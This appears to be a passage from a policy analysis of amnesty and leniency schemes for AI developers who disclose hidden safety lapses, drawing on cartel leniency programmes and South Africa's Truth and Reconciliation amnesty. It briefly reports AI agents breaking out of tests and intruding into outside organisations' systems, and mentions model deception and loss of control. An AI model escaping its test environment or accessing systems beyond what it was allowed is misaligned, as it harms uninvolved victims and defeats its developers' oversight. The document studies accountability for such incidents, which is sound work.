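Criminal liability is less certain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, punishes unauthorized access to computers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told KQED that a foreign state that deliberately did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have violated the Act. But its main offences require intent, which a developer may lack if its agents escape during a test. According to Merken and Scarcella, prosecutors could argue that the developer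 knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. The Justice Department decides whether to bring federal charges, and state prosecutors decide separately whether to bring charges under state law.

Eastland reports that a new White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents in October. Since there is no general federal duty to report them, it is unclear what the task force could promise to forgive.

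Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this rule, but it cannot waive shareholders' claims. Those claims will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public. If an intrusion exposes personal information, as the hospital case might, state breach-notification laws and federal healthcare rules also apply.

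### Claims that belong to victims and business partners

The hospital could sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care, and caused its losses. A product liability claim requires a defective product, so it is a worse fit for a model the developer was still testing and had not sold.

Courts have few precedents to follow. Eastland reports that the law has not settled how careful developers must be, or how they share responsibility with their models' users. In an internal test, the developer is also the user, so it has fewer others to share responsibility with.

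SB 53 and the RAISE Act give victims no new right to sue for a violation, but both preserve rights and remedies under other laws. Even if a state attorney general waived every penalty in either act, a victim such as a hospital would keep its claim under those other laws.

A developer's contracts with cloud providers, customers or insurers may also have required prompt notice of security incidents. If the developer hid one, the other party might be able to end the contract or refuse a payment, and only that party can give up that right.

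| Exposure | Deadline for disclosure | Maximum official penalty | Who can forgive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | $1m per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | $1m, then $3m per later violation | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of yearly sales | European Commission |
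| Consumer protection law | No general deadline | Depends on the case | FTC, for its own case |
| Computer-crime law | No general deadline | Depends on the offence | Federal or state prosecutors, each for their own charges |
| Securities law | Four business days, for material incidents at public companies | Depends on the case | SEC, for its own case; shareholders, for theirs |
| Negligence and product liability | No general deadline | None; the victim can recover damages | Each victim |
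| Contracts | Set by the contract | None; the contract sets the remedy | The other party |

### What the current investigations teach other companies

The FTC has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer. The investigation became public on 30 September amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). Two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations and was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its planned share offering, the FTC demanded testimony from company executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

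In Europe, both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. Constantin reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Stanciuc, by 4 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the OpenAI breach, even though SB 53 did not require a report.

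A company with a hidden lapse could easily conclude that disclosure leads to subpoenas. The Anthropic case supports this most strongly, because the company searched for intrusions that its victims had not noticed, published what it found, and then came under investigation. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence because Hugging Face had already detected the attack and called in law enforcement, so silence might not have protected OpenAI for long. Concealment could also have given the FTC a stronger deception case.

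But neither company can show that its openness benefited it. Regulators who want other companies to come forward could say how they would have treated Anthropic if someone else had found the intrusions. The AI Office's reaction also suggests that companies need to know in advance which documents would count as full disclosure.

### The problem of reach

If California's attorney general offered to forgive SB 53 penalties in exchange for a confession, the hospital developer would save at most $1m for a single violation. With $100m at stake, confessing would still cost it $99m, so confessing would be cheaper than staying silent only if the probability of detection exceeded 0.99. The offer would save the developer nothing if the lapse did not violate SB 53.

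A developer's disclosure could also reach authorities that had not promised amnesty. SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It exempts the reports from public-records requests but does not stop anyone from using them as evidence. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue. A developer might avoid a $1m penalty in California but give federal prosecutors the evidence for a much larger case.

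The number of authorities that can penalize AI developers is growing. California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). A promise of amnesty from California does not bind either state, and no American promise binds the European Commission.

### How to bind the other authorities

A statute is the most reliable way to grant amnesty within the territory of the legislature that passes it. California could forgive its own penalties and limit claims under California law, but it could not restrain the FTC or another state. Congress could bind every federal agency and override, or preempt, state law, and preemption can extend to private lawsuits under state law. Foreign governments would still be free to act.

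A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would address part of this problem through preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. The bill would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

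Three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorized access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control. The bill doesn't define "loss of control," but on a natural reading the term would cover a breakout like OpenAI's, making it reportable. Failing to report such a breakout would then violate federal law, and a federal amnesty could forgive that violation.

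The bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Developers would report to the Commerce Department instead of several states. But the bill would preserve general law, so the hospital could still sue for negligence. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An amnesty should not limit that power, since a suspension would protect people from a present danger rather than punish the company for a past one.

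Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, each state can already designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state one. Legislators could apply this more modest approach to amnesty, so that a company admitted to a federal scheme would owe no state penalty for the same lapse.

Without new legislation, the FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could sign a joint agreement, each promising to honour the same terms within the limits of its discretion. Uber's non-prosecution agreement gave much narrower protection because it bound only one US Attorney's office. But if 11 authorities signed a joint agreement and a twelfth that could impose a $600m fine did not, the company might still stay silent. The agencies also could not waive victims' claims.

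Use protection requires less of the other authorities, who could still bring a case but could not use the company's confession as evidence. It helps the company most when nobody else has good records, and little if the hospital can prove the intrusion from its own network logs, which the confession would prompt it to check. The legislature would have to write the protection into law to bind courts and private plaintiffs, and a foreign court could still ignore it.

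### What victims would lose

Private damages are the largest item in the hospital example, but cancelling them would make the hospital and its patients pay for a public benefit. They did not cause the failure and might have no say in the bargain. Courts might also question a law that cancelled claims after the injury had happened.

Victims cannot sue over an intrusion they have not noticed. The organisations that Anthropic contacted in July, for example, had not noticed theirs. In the hospital example, if the developer stays silent, the intrusion has a 0.2 probability of being detected, so the victims' $60m claim is worth $12m on average. A guaranteed payment of more than $12m would leave them better off.

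The developer might not agree to pay that much. Suppose the authority waives the fine, and confessing costs the developer $15m in lost business. Staying silent costs it $20m on average, so it will confess only if it has to pay less than $5m in damages. Any offer the developer would accept therefore gives the victims less than the $12m they could expect if it stayed silent.

A higher detection probability can remove this conflict. At a probability of 0.5, silence costs the developer $50m on average, so it would agree to pay up to $35m in damages. The victims could expect an average of $30m if the developer stayed silent, so a payment between $30m and $35m would suit both sides. With these figures, the two sides can agree on a payment only if the detection probability is above 0.375. Below that, a public fund or a levy on developers would have to cover the shortfall, or the victims would bear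 it.

Victims may also value an early warning. In the earlier example, replacing the exposed passwords prevented $15m of further harm, and a hospital might accept less compensation in exchange for learning about the intrusion in time. A scheme could let the hospital choose between a quick payment and its right to sue. The developer would then have to decide whether to confess without knowing which the hospital would choose.

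## Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Like a developer with a hidden safety lapse, a cartel member can often expect to escape punishment by saying nothing. But each member knows enough to expose the others. Antitrust authorities exploit this by offering the best terms to the first member that confesses.

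The US Department of Justice began its leniency programme in 1978, revised it in 1993 and extended it to individuals in 1994, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008). Before the 1993 revision, prosecutors decided case by case whether a company that confessed would escape prosecution. The department's *Corporate Leniency Policy* (1993) replaced that discretion with a commitment that leniency "will be granted" to a company that reports before an investigation has begun and meets six conditions. The revision also protected officers and employees who came forward with the company.

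Applications rose twenty-fold after the redesign, according to *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. US prosecutors were also getting tougher on cartels at the time, so the redesign may not explain the whole increase.

### From marker to final letter

Suppose a lawyer at a packaging company finds emails suggesting that its sales managers have been fixing prices with rivals. She calls the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and asks for a marker, which holds the company's place in the queue for leniency. *7-3.000*, the part of the Department's manual on antitrust crime, requires her to report some evidence of a criminal violation, describe its general nature, identify the product and name her client. While the company holds the marker, no other member of the same conspiracy can get one, so the company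 can come forward before it has finished investigating without losing its place to a rival.

The company must then supply the evidence, confess as a company rather than through isolated confessions by employees, and cooperate throughout the investigation. It must also use its best efforts to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. It is ineligible if it forced anyone else to take part or was clearly the cartel's leader or originator.

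Once a company has provided enough information, the division issues a conditional leniency letter. It normally issues the final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions of other members are over and it has verified that the company was eligible and met its obligations. Until then, the company can lose its protection. In 2004 the department withdrew conditional leniency from the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen because it believed the company had stayed in the cartel after claiming to have left. Prosecutors indicted Stolt-Nielsen in 2006, but a federal judge dismissed the case the next year after finding that the company had kept its side of the agreement.

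How much protection the company gets depends on what the division already knows. If the division has no investigation and no information from another source, leniency also covers the company's current directors, officers and employees, as long as they cooperate. A company that comes forward later can still qualify if it is the first to do so, the division does not yet have evidence likely to convict it, and the division decides that leniency would be fair to others. In that case, the division may still prosecute individuals.

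Since 2022, a company seeking leniency must report the collusion promptly after discovering it, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. A company that waits to see whether a rival will confess can now lose its claim to leniency even if no rival comes forward.

Leniency does not stop customers from suing, and US law lets victims of a cartel recover three times their losses. Since 2004, under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act, a successful leniency applicant that also helps the plaintiffs pays only for the actual losses. If the packaging company's own customers lost $20m, it would owe them $20m instead of $60m. The other cartel members remain liable for the rest, so the victims can still recover the full amount.

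### Graded reductions in the European Union

In the US, only one company can receive leniency for a given cartel, although later ones can negotiate plea deals. The European Commission also reduces fines for later companies. Under its 2006 rules, the first company to provide the necessary evidence pays no fine. The next company whose evidence adds significant value gets a reduction of 30 to 50 percent, the one after that 20 to 30 percent, and any others up to 20 percent.

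These discounts give the Commission more witnesses, but they also reduce the advantage of confessing first. Lapenta notes that leaving the exact discount uncertain gives a company a reason to keep supplying evidence. EU law also limits the damages that the company with immunity must pay. That company normally compensates only its own direct and indirect customers, and it pays other victims only if the remaining cartel members cannot.

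### The race in numbers

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of leniency in a laboratory market with two companies. Its figures, converted here from points into millions of dollars, can illustrate the race to confess.

Companies A and B each earn an extra $80m if their cartel lasts for another period. If neither confesses, the authority has a 10 percent chance of finding the cartel and fining each company $200m. The expected fine is $20m, so joint silence is worth $60m to each. A confession ends the cartel and the extra profit. If only one company confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays $200m. If both confess, they pay $100m each.

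| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A gains $60m; B gains $60m | A loses $200m; B pays nothing |
| A confesses | A pays nothing; B loses $200m | A loses $100m; B loses $100m |

If A is sure that B will stay silent, A should stay silent too. But A should confess if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that B will confess. B makes the same calculation about A. A rumour that B has hired an antitrust lawyer could therefore lead A to confess, even if B never planned to.

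The race to confess depends on the reward for confessing before anyone else. If every confessor's penalty were halved regardless of order, A would confess only if it thought B was more than 62 percent likely to confess. Without any leniency, A would never gain by confessing.

### Evidence from real cartels

It is hard to tell whether leniency reduces the number of cartels, because nobody can count the hidden ones. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied this indirectly, using all US indictments and information reports over a 20-year span that included the 1993 revision.

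The method is to look for a rise in discoveries followed by a fall. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority discovers 10 percent of them a year. If leniency doubles the discovery rate, the authority finds 20. If discoveries later return to ten a year while the rate stays at 20 percent, only 50 cartels remain. Lapenta reports that Miller found an immediate jump in discoveries and then a quick return to the earlier level. The jump remained after Miller accounted for the business cycle, the division's budget and the size of fines.

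The jump in discoveries is good evidence that leniency exposed existing cartels. The later fall is weaker evidence of deterrence, because discoveries would also have fallen if the remaining cartels had become better at hiding. As Lapenta points out, the method assumes that discovered cartels resemble undiscovered ones.

Brenner's 2009 study of EU cases from 1990 to 2003 found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced leniency in 1996, according to Bigoni and colleagues. But the EU made important changes to its programme in 2002, so the study provides little evidence about the current version. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence for a US-style offer than for leniency in general.

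### Evidence from laboratory markets

In an experiment, researchers can see every cartel, including those that an authority would miss. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) kept participants in the same groups of three throughout. According to Bigoni and colleagues' summary of the results, leniency reduced cartel formation and prices, and members of the remaining cartels betrayed each other more often. Leniency did not stop convicted groups from forming new cartels.

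Participants in that experiment could report a cartel only after everyone had seen the prices. Bigoni and colleagues also let their participants report secretly beforehand, so a participant could undercut a partner and confess at the same time. They recruited 390 people in Stockholm and Rome and assigned each to one set of rules. A pair that agreed to discuss prices counted as a cartel.

With no enforcement, a cartel existed in 96 percent of periods. Fines alone reduced this to 58 percent, and adding leniency reduced it to 26 percent. Under leniency, 70 percent of participants who undercut an agreed price also secretly reported the cartel, while almost none did with fines alone.

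Fewer cartels formed under leniency, but those that did were more stable. The researchers suggest that participants expected very low prices after someone betrayed the cartel and reported it, which made betrayal less attractive. Average prices under leniency were no lower than with no enforcement. They were lower than under fines alone, but fines alone had raised prices. Prices fell to the competitive level only when a lone confessor also received the other company's fine as a reward.

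These participants could exchange only proposed prices, whereas real executives can make promises and threats. The Berlin School of Economics' *The leniency rule revisited* describes an experiment in which participants communicated freely and leniency had no significant effect on cartels or prices. Fines in that experiment also depended on evidence from both the conversations and the prices. Laboratory markets with students cannot establish how large companies behave, but they are a reason not to treat a large number of confessions as proof that leniency works.

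### Cheaper collusion and sacrificial confessions

Leniency can also encourage cartels by reducing the fines that their members expect to pay. Motta and Polo made this argument in 2003, in a paper that began the economic theory of antitrust leniency. But they also argued that leniency helps an authority with a limited budget, because confessions make its cases easier to prove.

Suppose a hypothetical five-member cartel would earn each member $45m. The authority has a 30 percent chance of catching it, and the fine is $200m per company. Each member's expected fine is $60m, so the cartel is not worth forming. If every member can halve its fine by cooperating once caught, the expected fine drops to $30m and the cartel becomes profitable. To restore the original deterrence, the authority would have to double its chance of catching the cartel to 60 percent.

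If only one member can escape its fine, and each is equally likely to be that member, the expected fine falls only to $48m. The cartel is still not worth forming, even before counting the risk of betrayal. This supports rewarding only the first confessor. The argument is weaker when an offence has a single offender, because a full waiver then removes the whole penalty.

Companies may also choose which offence to confess. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) models companies that collude in several products. If an authority links leniency across products, companies may form "sacrificial cartels" in less valuable products and confess those to reduce the risk of conviction in more valuable ones. An AI developer might similarly disclose a minor safety failure in the hope that investigators would look no further, though it would be very unlikely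 to create one for this purpose.

### Why fewer companies now apply

Authorities came to depend heavily on these confessions. Lapenta cites a review finding that all but two of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017 under its current leniency rules began with an applicant for immunity. But applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, and most of the drop came before the pandemic.

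The decline has since partly reversed. The OECD's latest figures, which exclude the US, show applications rising by 58 percent in 2023 and falling by 20 percent in 2024. Compounded, the yearly changes put the 2024 total about 37 percent below the 2015 total. OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016.

Leniency applications started 11 percent of enforcement actions in 2025, according to the law-firm survey *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026). Complaints started 32 percent, authorities' own initiatives started 25 percent, and the origin of 29 percent was unknown. The survey also includes abuses by dominant companies, which leniency programmes generally don't cover, so leniency applications probably started a higher share of cartel cases.

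Private damages are the most widely discussed cause of the decline. A company with immunity usually has no reason to appeal, so the decision against it becomes final early and plaintiffs can pursue it first. In the two-company example, suppose each company must also pay $60m in damages if the cartel is exposed, no matter who confesses. A would then confess only if it thought the chance of B confessing was above 53 percent, compared with 37.5 percent without the damages.

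*The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity* (Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which damage claims discouraged people from forming cartels but made the cartels that did form more stable. The added stability disappeared when the confessor was protected from damages as well as fines.

The evidence from actual leniency applications is less clear. Lapenta examined nine EU countries that had recently introduced private damages and found that applications declined in most of them afterwards. But in some countries the decline had started earlier, and US applications also fell although the rules on damages there had not changed. Lapenta concludes that no single cause fully explains the trend.

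The OECD lists several other possible reasons for the fall in leniency applications. Successful enforcement may have left fewer cartels to confess. Authorities may have relied so much on confessions that they searched less for cartels, which made staying silent safer. Cases have become more complex, so cooperation costs more. The threat of prison can push executives to confess, but it can also make cartel members work harder to prevent betrayal. In Australia, applications fell in the four years after the country introduced jail sentences for cartel offences in 2009.

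### Who could betray an AI developer

Without B in the two-company example, nobody can confess before A, and A does better by staying silent. A developer is in the same position if only its own management knows about its lapse, although it still has to consider the ordinary risk of discovery.

Several of the 2026 lapses did involve outsiders, though few of those outsiders needed an amnesty themselves.

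| Who else may know | Known or possible case | Does it need leniency? | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing partner | The outside laboratory whose test led Google's Gemini into three companies | Possibly, if its own set-up was at fault | A race is possible |
| Government evaluator | The UK AI Security Institute, which reported what it saw | No | Silence is unlikely to work |
| Victim | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion | No | The developer has to confess before the victim identifies it |
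| Cloud host | No known case; a host may hold network logs | Only if it broke its own duties | Discovery is somewhat more likely |
| Rival with the same flaw | Anthropic began its own search after OpenAI's announcement | Yes, for its own lapse | One confession may lead investigators to the other company |

Employees may know as well, but paying individuals to report raises separate questions, which belong with whistleblower law.

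The testing partner comes closest to a fellow cartel member, because both companies may hold logs and each may be able to blame the other for a badly isolated test. Suppose that in the hospital case an outside laboratory ran the test, and that the authority will waive the $10m fine for whichever company confesses first. If the developer confesses first, it still owes $60m in damages and loses $15m of business, a total of $75m. Silence costs it $20m on average if the laboratory also stays silent, but $100m if the laboratory confesses. The developer should therefore confess if it thinks there is more than about a 69 percent chance that the laboratory will. If no laboratory were involved, the same offer would fail because confessing would cost the developer $75m and silence only $20m on average.

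Few testing companies would probably be as ready to confess as cartel members, who are competitors and can hurt a rival by confessing. A testing company that exposes a client may lose that client and worry others, and it may have signed a confidentiality agreement. To create a race to confess, a scheme would have to override contract terms that stop testers from reporting to the authority, and give testers their own protection.

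A race to confess could start more easily between developers that share a flaw. If two companies use the same faulty software to isolate their tests, investigators who learn of the flaw from one company's confession will know where to look at the other. The second company then has a reason to apply for leniency before investigators arrive, even if the authority does not reserve it for the first applicant.

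Reserving leniency for the first developer to confess would be harmful because it would give the others less reason to warn their victims. A second confession from a cartel mostly adds evidence about the same offence, but if two developers have each broken into a different hospital, the second confession reveals another victim, which may still be using exposed passwords. A shared deadline for confessing would put pressure on both developers without this drawback.

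### What would have to change

The US programme excludes a cartel's leader or originator from leniency, which makes sense when there are followers who could confess instead. This rule fits AI lapses badly because a developer acting alone would always be the originator, so it could exclude every applicant. An AI scheme could instead exclude companies that caused a lapse deliberately.

The 2004 limit on damages does not transfer easily either, because a developer that acted alone has no fellow offenders to pay the rest of the hospital's damages. A compensation fund could follow the "Fair Funds" that Lapenta describes in US securities law, through which the regulator can pass penalties it collects to injured investors. But if the authority waives the penalty for a developer that confesses, that money is not available to compensate the victim.

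The marker is easier to adapt. A developer could call the authority on the day it finds signs of an intrusion, identify the model and the test, and then have a fixed period to search its transcripts. If the hospital complained a week later, the marker would show that the developer had come forward first. Anthropic's late discovery of a fourth intrusion suggests that the marker should cover a defined set of test runs rather than a single incident. The authority would need to set a deadline and check progress, or a developer could reserve its place and put off the full account indefinitely.

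## South Africa's amnesty in exchange for full disclosure

The Amnesty Committee of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could free people who had killed or tortured for political reasons from criminal and civil liability if they told the whole truth. The Committee had to decide whether they had done so, sometimes with only the applicant's word to go on. Prosecutors in a cartel case, by comparison, can often check one member's confession against another's.

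The amnesty came out of the negotiations that ended apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule. The 1993 interim constitution promised amnesty for political offences, and Parliament set the terms in the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995). The Act required a committee to grant amnesty if the application met the formal requirements, the offence served a political objective in the country's past conflicts, and the applicant disclosed every relevant fact. Applicants did not have to show remorse.

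### From application to decision

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (2003) describes the procedure in the sixth volume of its report.

1. An individual applied in writing and under oath, naming the incident, the victims, the political objective and any orders received. Organisations could not apply.
2. Investigators collected police, court and prison records, and took statements from victims and witnesses.
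3. A panel of at least three committee members, one of them a judge, could refuse an application without a hearing if the act had no political objective. It could also grant one without a hearing if the act was political but fell short of a gross violation of human rights, meaning killing, abduction, torture or severe ill-treatment.
4. Gross violations went to a public hearing. Victims and anyone the applicant had implicated received at least 14 days' notice. The applicant testified first and the victims afterwards. Victims or their lawyers could cross-examine the applicant, within limits set by the panel.
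5. The panel gave written reasons. A grant ended all criminal and civil liability for the act, including the liability of the applicant's employer, and freed applicants who were in prison for it.

If an amnesty application was refused, prosecutors could still bring charges, but they could not use the application, or any evidence it had led them to, in a criminal case. This was stronger than ordinary use protection, which covers only the confession itself.

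### Dates and numbers

The amnesty originally covered offences from 1 March 1960 to 5 December 1993. The negotiators chose the 1993 cutoff partly to deter violence that would disrupt the first democratic election. The government later moved it to 10 May 1994, the day Nelson Mandela became president, because many people who had kept fighting had since joined the democratic process. Some people the original cutoff had failed to deter could therefore still get amnesty, which gives future offenders a reason to expect that a cutoff will move.

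The application deadline also moved, from 14 December 1996 to 30 September 1997. The committee had received only 197 applications by the end of April 1996. By 6 December, a week before the first deadline, it had received about 3,500, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty*. The Los Angeles Times' *Deadline in S. Africa Spurs Amnesty Pleas* reports that at least 1,200 more arrived in the last days before an interim deadline in May 1997, bringing the total above 7,000. The committee had 13 staff in April 1997 and eventually grew to 94, but it did not finish until May 2001.

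The official count is 7,115 amnesty applications, covering more than 14,000 incidents. The committee decided 5,489 of the applications without a hearing. *Truth Commission*, a summary by the United States Institute of Peace, lists 5,392 refusals and 849 grants, which is about 12 percent of all applications. Some later counts, which include the committee's last decisions, put the number of grants above 1,000.

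The low success rate does not mean that most applicants failed the disclosure test. About 65 percent of applications came from people in custody, who could hope for release if they presented an ordinary crime as a political one. Applicants with clear links to the conflict succeeded much more often. The committee granted amnesty to 60 of the 109 applicants aligned with the Inkatha Freedom Party, a Zulu nationalist party, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*. For 30 members of the Northern Transvaal Security Branch, a police unit, the committee granted amnesty in 120 instances and refused it in nine, according to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business. Tutu truth and reconciliation*.

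### How the committee tested a disclosure

Applicants had to describe their own part in the incident and everyone else's, from planning to execution. They also had to disclose what they did afterwards, such as destroying evidence. But they did not have to mention any other incident. Critics objected that this let applicants hold back the crimes nobody was likely to uncover. The committee believed the Act allowed no other reading, though it accepted that the criticism was "serious and substantial".

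After the closing date, applicants could add detail to an incident they had already mentioned, but normally could not introduce a new one. The committee made an exception for applicants who had said in their original application that they might have taken part in other incidents they could not yet recall.

Jeffrey Benzien, a police officer in Cape Town, applied for amnesty for killing the activist Ashley Kriel and torturing several detainees. He admitted suffocating detainees with a wet bag and lying about it in court. He could not remember where on Peter Jacobs's body he had applied electric shocks, but when Jacobs reminded him, he conceded that Jacobs could be right. His account of Kriel's death was inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, which the committee attributed partly to his describing a fast-moving struggle ten years later.

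It granted him amnesty in 1999. The decision (Truth and Reconciliation Commission, 1999) discusses the political objective at some length but does not explicitly find that he had disclosed everything. It even grants him amnesty for assaulting two men, although it says there was no evidence that he had ill-treated them. That is hard to reconcile with a strict exchange of amnesty for truth.

The committee was much more demanding with Clive Derby-Lewis and Janusz Walus, who had assassinated Chris Hani, the leader of the South African Communist Party, in 1993. Police had found a list of names and addresses in Walus's flat, with Hani numbered third. Derby-Lewis, a senior member of the Conservative Party, insisted that the two men had discussed only one target. He also said he had obtained the pistol for self-defence, and its silencer mainly to practise at home without disturbing the neighbours.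 Walus first claimed he had planned the killing alone, and later said Derby-Lewis had ordered it.

The committee refused both applications in April 1999. It found that the men had not fully disclosed the purpose of the list, why they had ranked the names, why they had obtained the pistol and silencer, or whether Walus was acting on orders. It also found that they had not acted for their party, which had no policy of assassination, so the applications would have failed even with full disclosure. The High Court upheld the decision in 2000 and agreed that the men's evidence on the main disputed points was false.

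In both cases the committee could check the confession against a surviving victim's memory or evidence from a police search. When other witnesses were dead or impossible to trace, the committee had only one version and had to judge it by how probable it seemed. The commission admitted in its report that there was no foolproof way to prevent abuse in such cases. It also noted that applicants with lawyers usually put as little as possible in their written applications.

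Applicants had to admit an offence, which produced some perverse results. Among men convicted over the same killings, those who admitted guilt could go free while those who said they were innocent stayed in prison, even when the committee thought they had been wrongly convicted. The committee could only refer their cases to the president. It also turned down 27 leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the former liberation movement then in government, who had accepted collective responsibility without describing any offence of their own. Human Rights Watch (1999) supported that decision, arguing that applicants had to take individual responsibility.

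### The challenge by victims' families

In 1996, the Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO), a black political party, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the amnesty. Relatives of murdered activists joined the case, including the widow of Steve Biko, who had died in police custody in 1977. They argued that the amnesty took away their constitutional right to have a court settle their claims.

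The court upheld the amnesty in *Azanian Peoples Organization (AZAPO) and Others v President of the Republic* (1996). It accepted that the amnesty limited the families' right, but held that the interim constitution had authorised this by promising amnesty. Ismail Mahomed wrote in the main judgment that the people who committed apartheid's crimes often held the only usable evidence of them. He reasoned that a right to prosecute was worth little to a family that could not prove what had happened, and that amnesty gave the perpetrators a reason to explain it.

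Mahomed applied the same argument to civil claims, since someone who could still lose everything in a lawsuit would have a strong reason to stay silent. The court justified ending the state's own liability differently, because immunity from lawsuits would not lead the state to confess. It held that Parliament could spend limited public money on wider reparations and reconstruction instead of paying only victims who could prove a claim. It also found that international law did not forbid the amnesty, and stressed that the move to democracy might have failed without it.

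The commission's report cites the judgment as support for the state's duty to pay reparations. But perpetrators benefited as soon as the committee granted them amnesty, while victims had to wait for the government to pay. In his foreword to the 2003 volume, the commission's chairman, Archbishop Desmond Tutu, regretted that the country still owed victims so much.

### What the offer brought out

Many applications described crimes that the police had never investigated. The 30 members of the Northern Transvaal Security Branch sought amnesty for crimes that included 45 murders and 22 abductions. Former police officers and prosecution witnesses admitted lying at earlier trials. The process also revealed that a court had convicted the wrong people of the killings at Eikenhof, based on false confessions. Officials had destroyed many security records between 1990 and 1994, so only the people involved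 still knew some of these facts.

The commission learned much less from the army than from the police. It counted 229 applicants from the police Security Branch, but only 31 from the armed forces. Only five soldiers applied for amnesty for acts outside South Africa, although the commission had received many reports of violations by the army in neighbouring countries. Few members of the former government applied either.

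The police faced a greater threat of prosecution than soldiers did, which probably explains part of this gap. In 1996, a court convicted Eugene de Kock, a police colonel who had run a death squad, and he implicated many of his colleagues. The Apartheid Museum says the first five Northern Transvaal officers rushed to apply for amnesty to escape prosecution. In October 1996, however, another court acquitted the former defence minister Magnus Malan and several senior officers of murder, which gave soldiers less reason to fear a trial.

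The timing fits this explanation but does not rule out others. Soldiers may have been more loyal to each other, or better at hiding their crimes. A South African amnesty also could not protect them from prosecution in Angola or Mozambique, so confessing to a raid in either country might have increased their legal risk.

Tutu argued that criminal trials would have revealed less than the amnesty hearings, because prosecutors would have had few witnesses apart from the conspirators and would probably have lost. He gave the example of Wouter Basson, who had run the apartheid government's chemical and biological weapons programme and was acquitted at trial. But weak prosecutions also make an amnesty less attractive, because someone who expects to be acquitted has little to gain from a public confession.

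### Refusals without prosecutions

A court had already convicted Hani's killers, so refusing them amnesty kept them in prison. The police officers involved in Biko's death were still free. They said he had hit his head during a scuffle and that they had acted lawfully. According to Polity's *TRC Amnesty Decision on Death of Steve Biko*, the committee refused four of them amnesty because the killing had no political objective and because it was not satisfied that they had disclosed everything or testified truthfully. A different panel had already refused a fifth.

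In 2003, the Justice Ministry announced that it would not prosecute any of the five officers. The Associated Press' *No Trial of Police in Biko Case* (2003) reports that officials lacked enough evidence for a murder charge, partly because there were no witnesses, and that the time limit for lesser charges had passed. Since the officers had failed the disclosure test and still avoided trial, anyone in a similar position who had never applied could conclude that silence had been safer.

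A judicial inquiry is now examining whether politicians deliberately blocked prosecutions. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced it in May 2025. Its chair is Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge who once sat on the Amnesty Committee. The inquiry can compel witnesses and documents, and its original budget was R45m for six months, according to Daily Maverick's *Khampepe Commission Connects Old Political Interference to Today's Criminal Justice Crisis* (2026).

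Witnesses have contradicted each other about political interference in the prosecutions. A retired police colonel testified that the national police commissioner, Jackie Selebi, ordered ten boxes of commission files sealed (Thamm, 2026, *Louis Bester, the man guarding TRC master file, tells inquiry Selebi ordered them sealed*). The son of one murdered activist testified that a deputy justice minister had described the lack of prosecutions as part of a negotiated settlement. The former deputy minister denies saying so (allAfrica, 2026, *'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions*). A former justice minister, Brigitte Mabandla, denies telling prosecutors to stop. Thabo Mbeki, who was president from 1999 to 2008 and one of the 27 ANC leaders refused amnesty, also denies interfering. He blames the prosecuting authority (Sokutu, 2026, *The NPA Should Take Full Responsibility for Failing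 TRC Victims and Families*).

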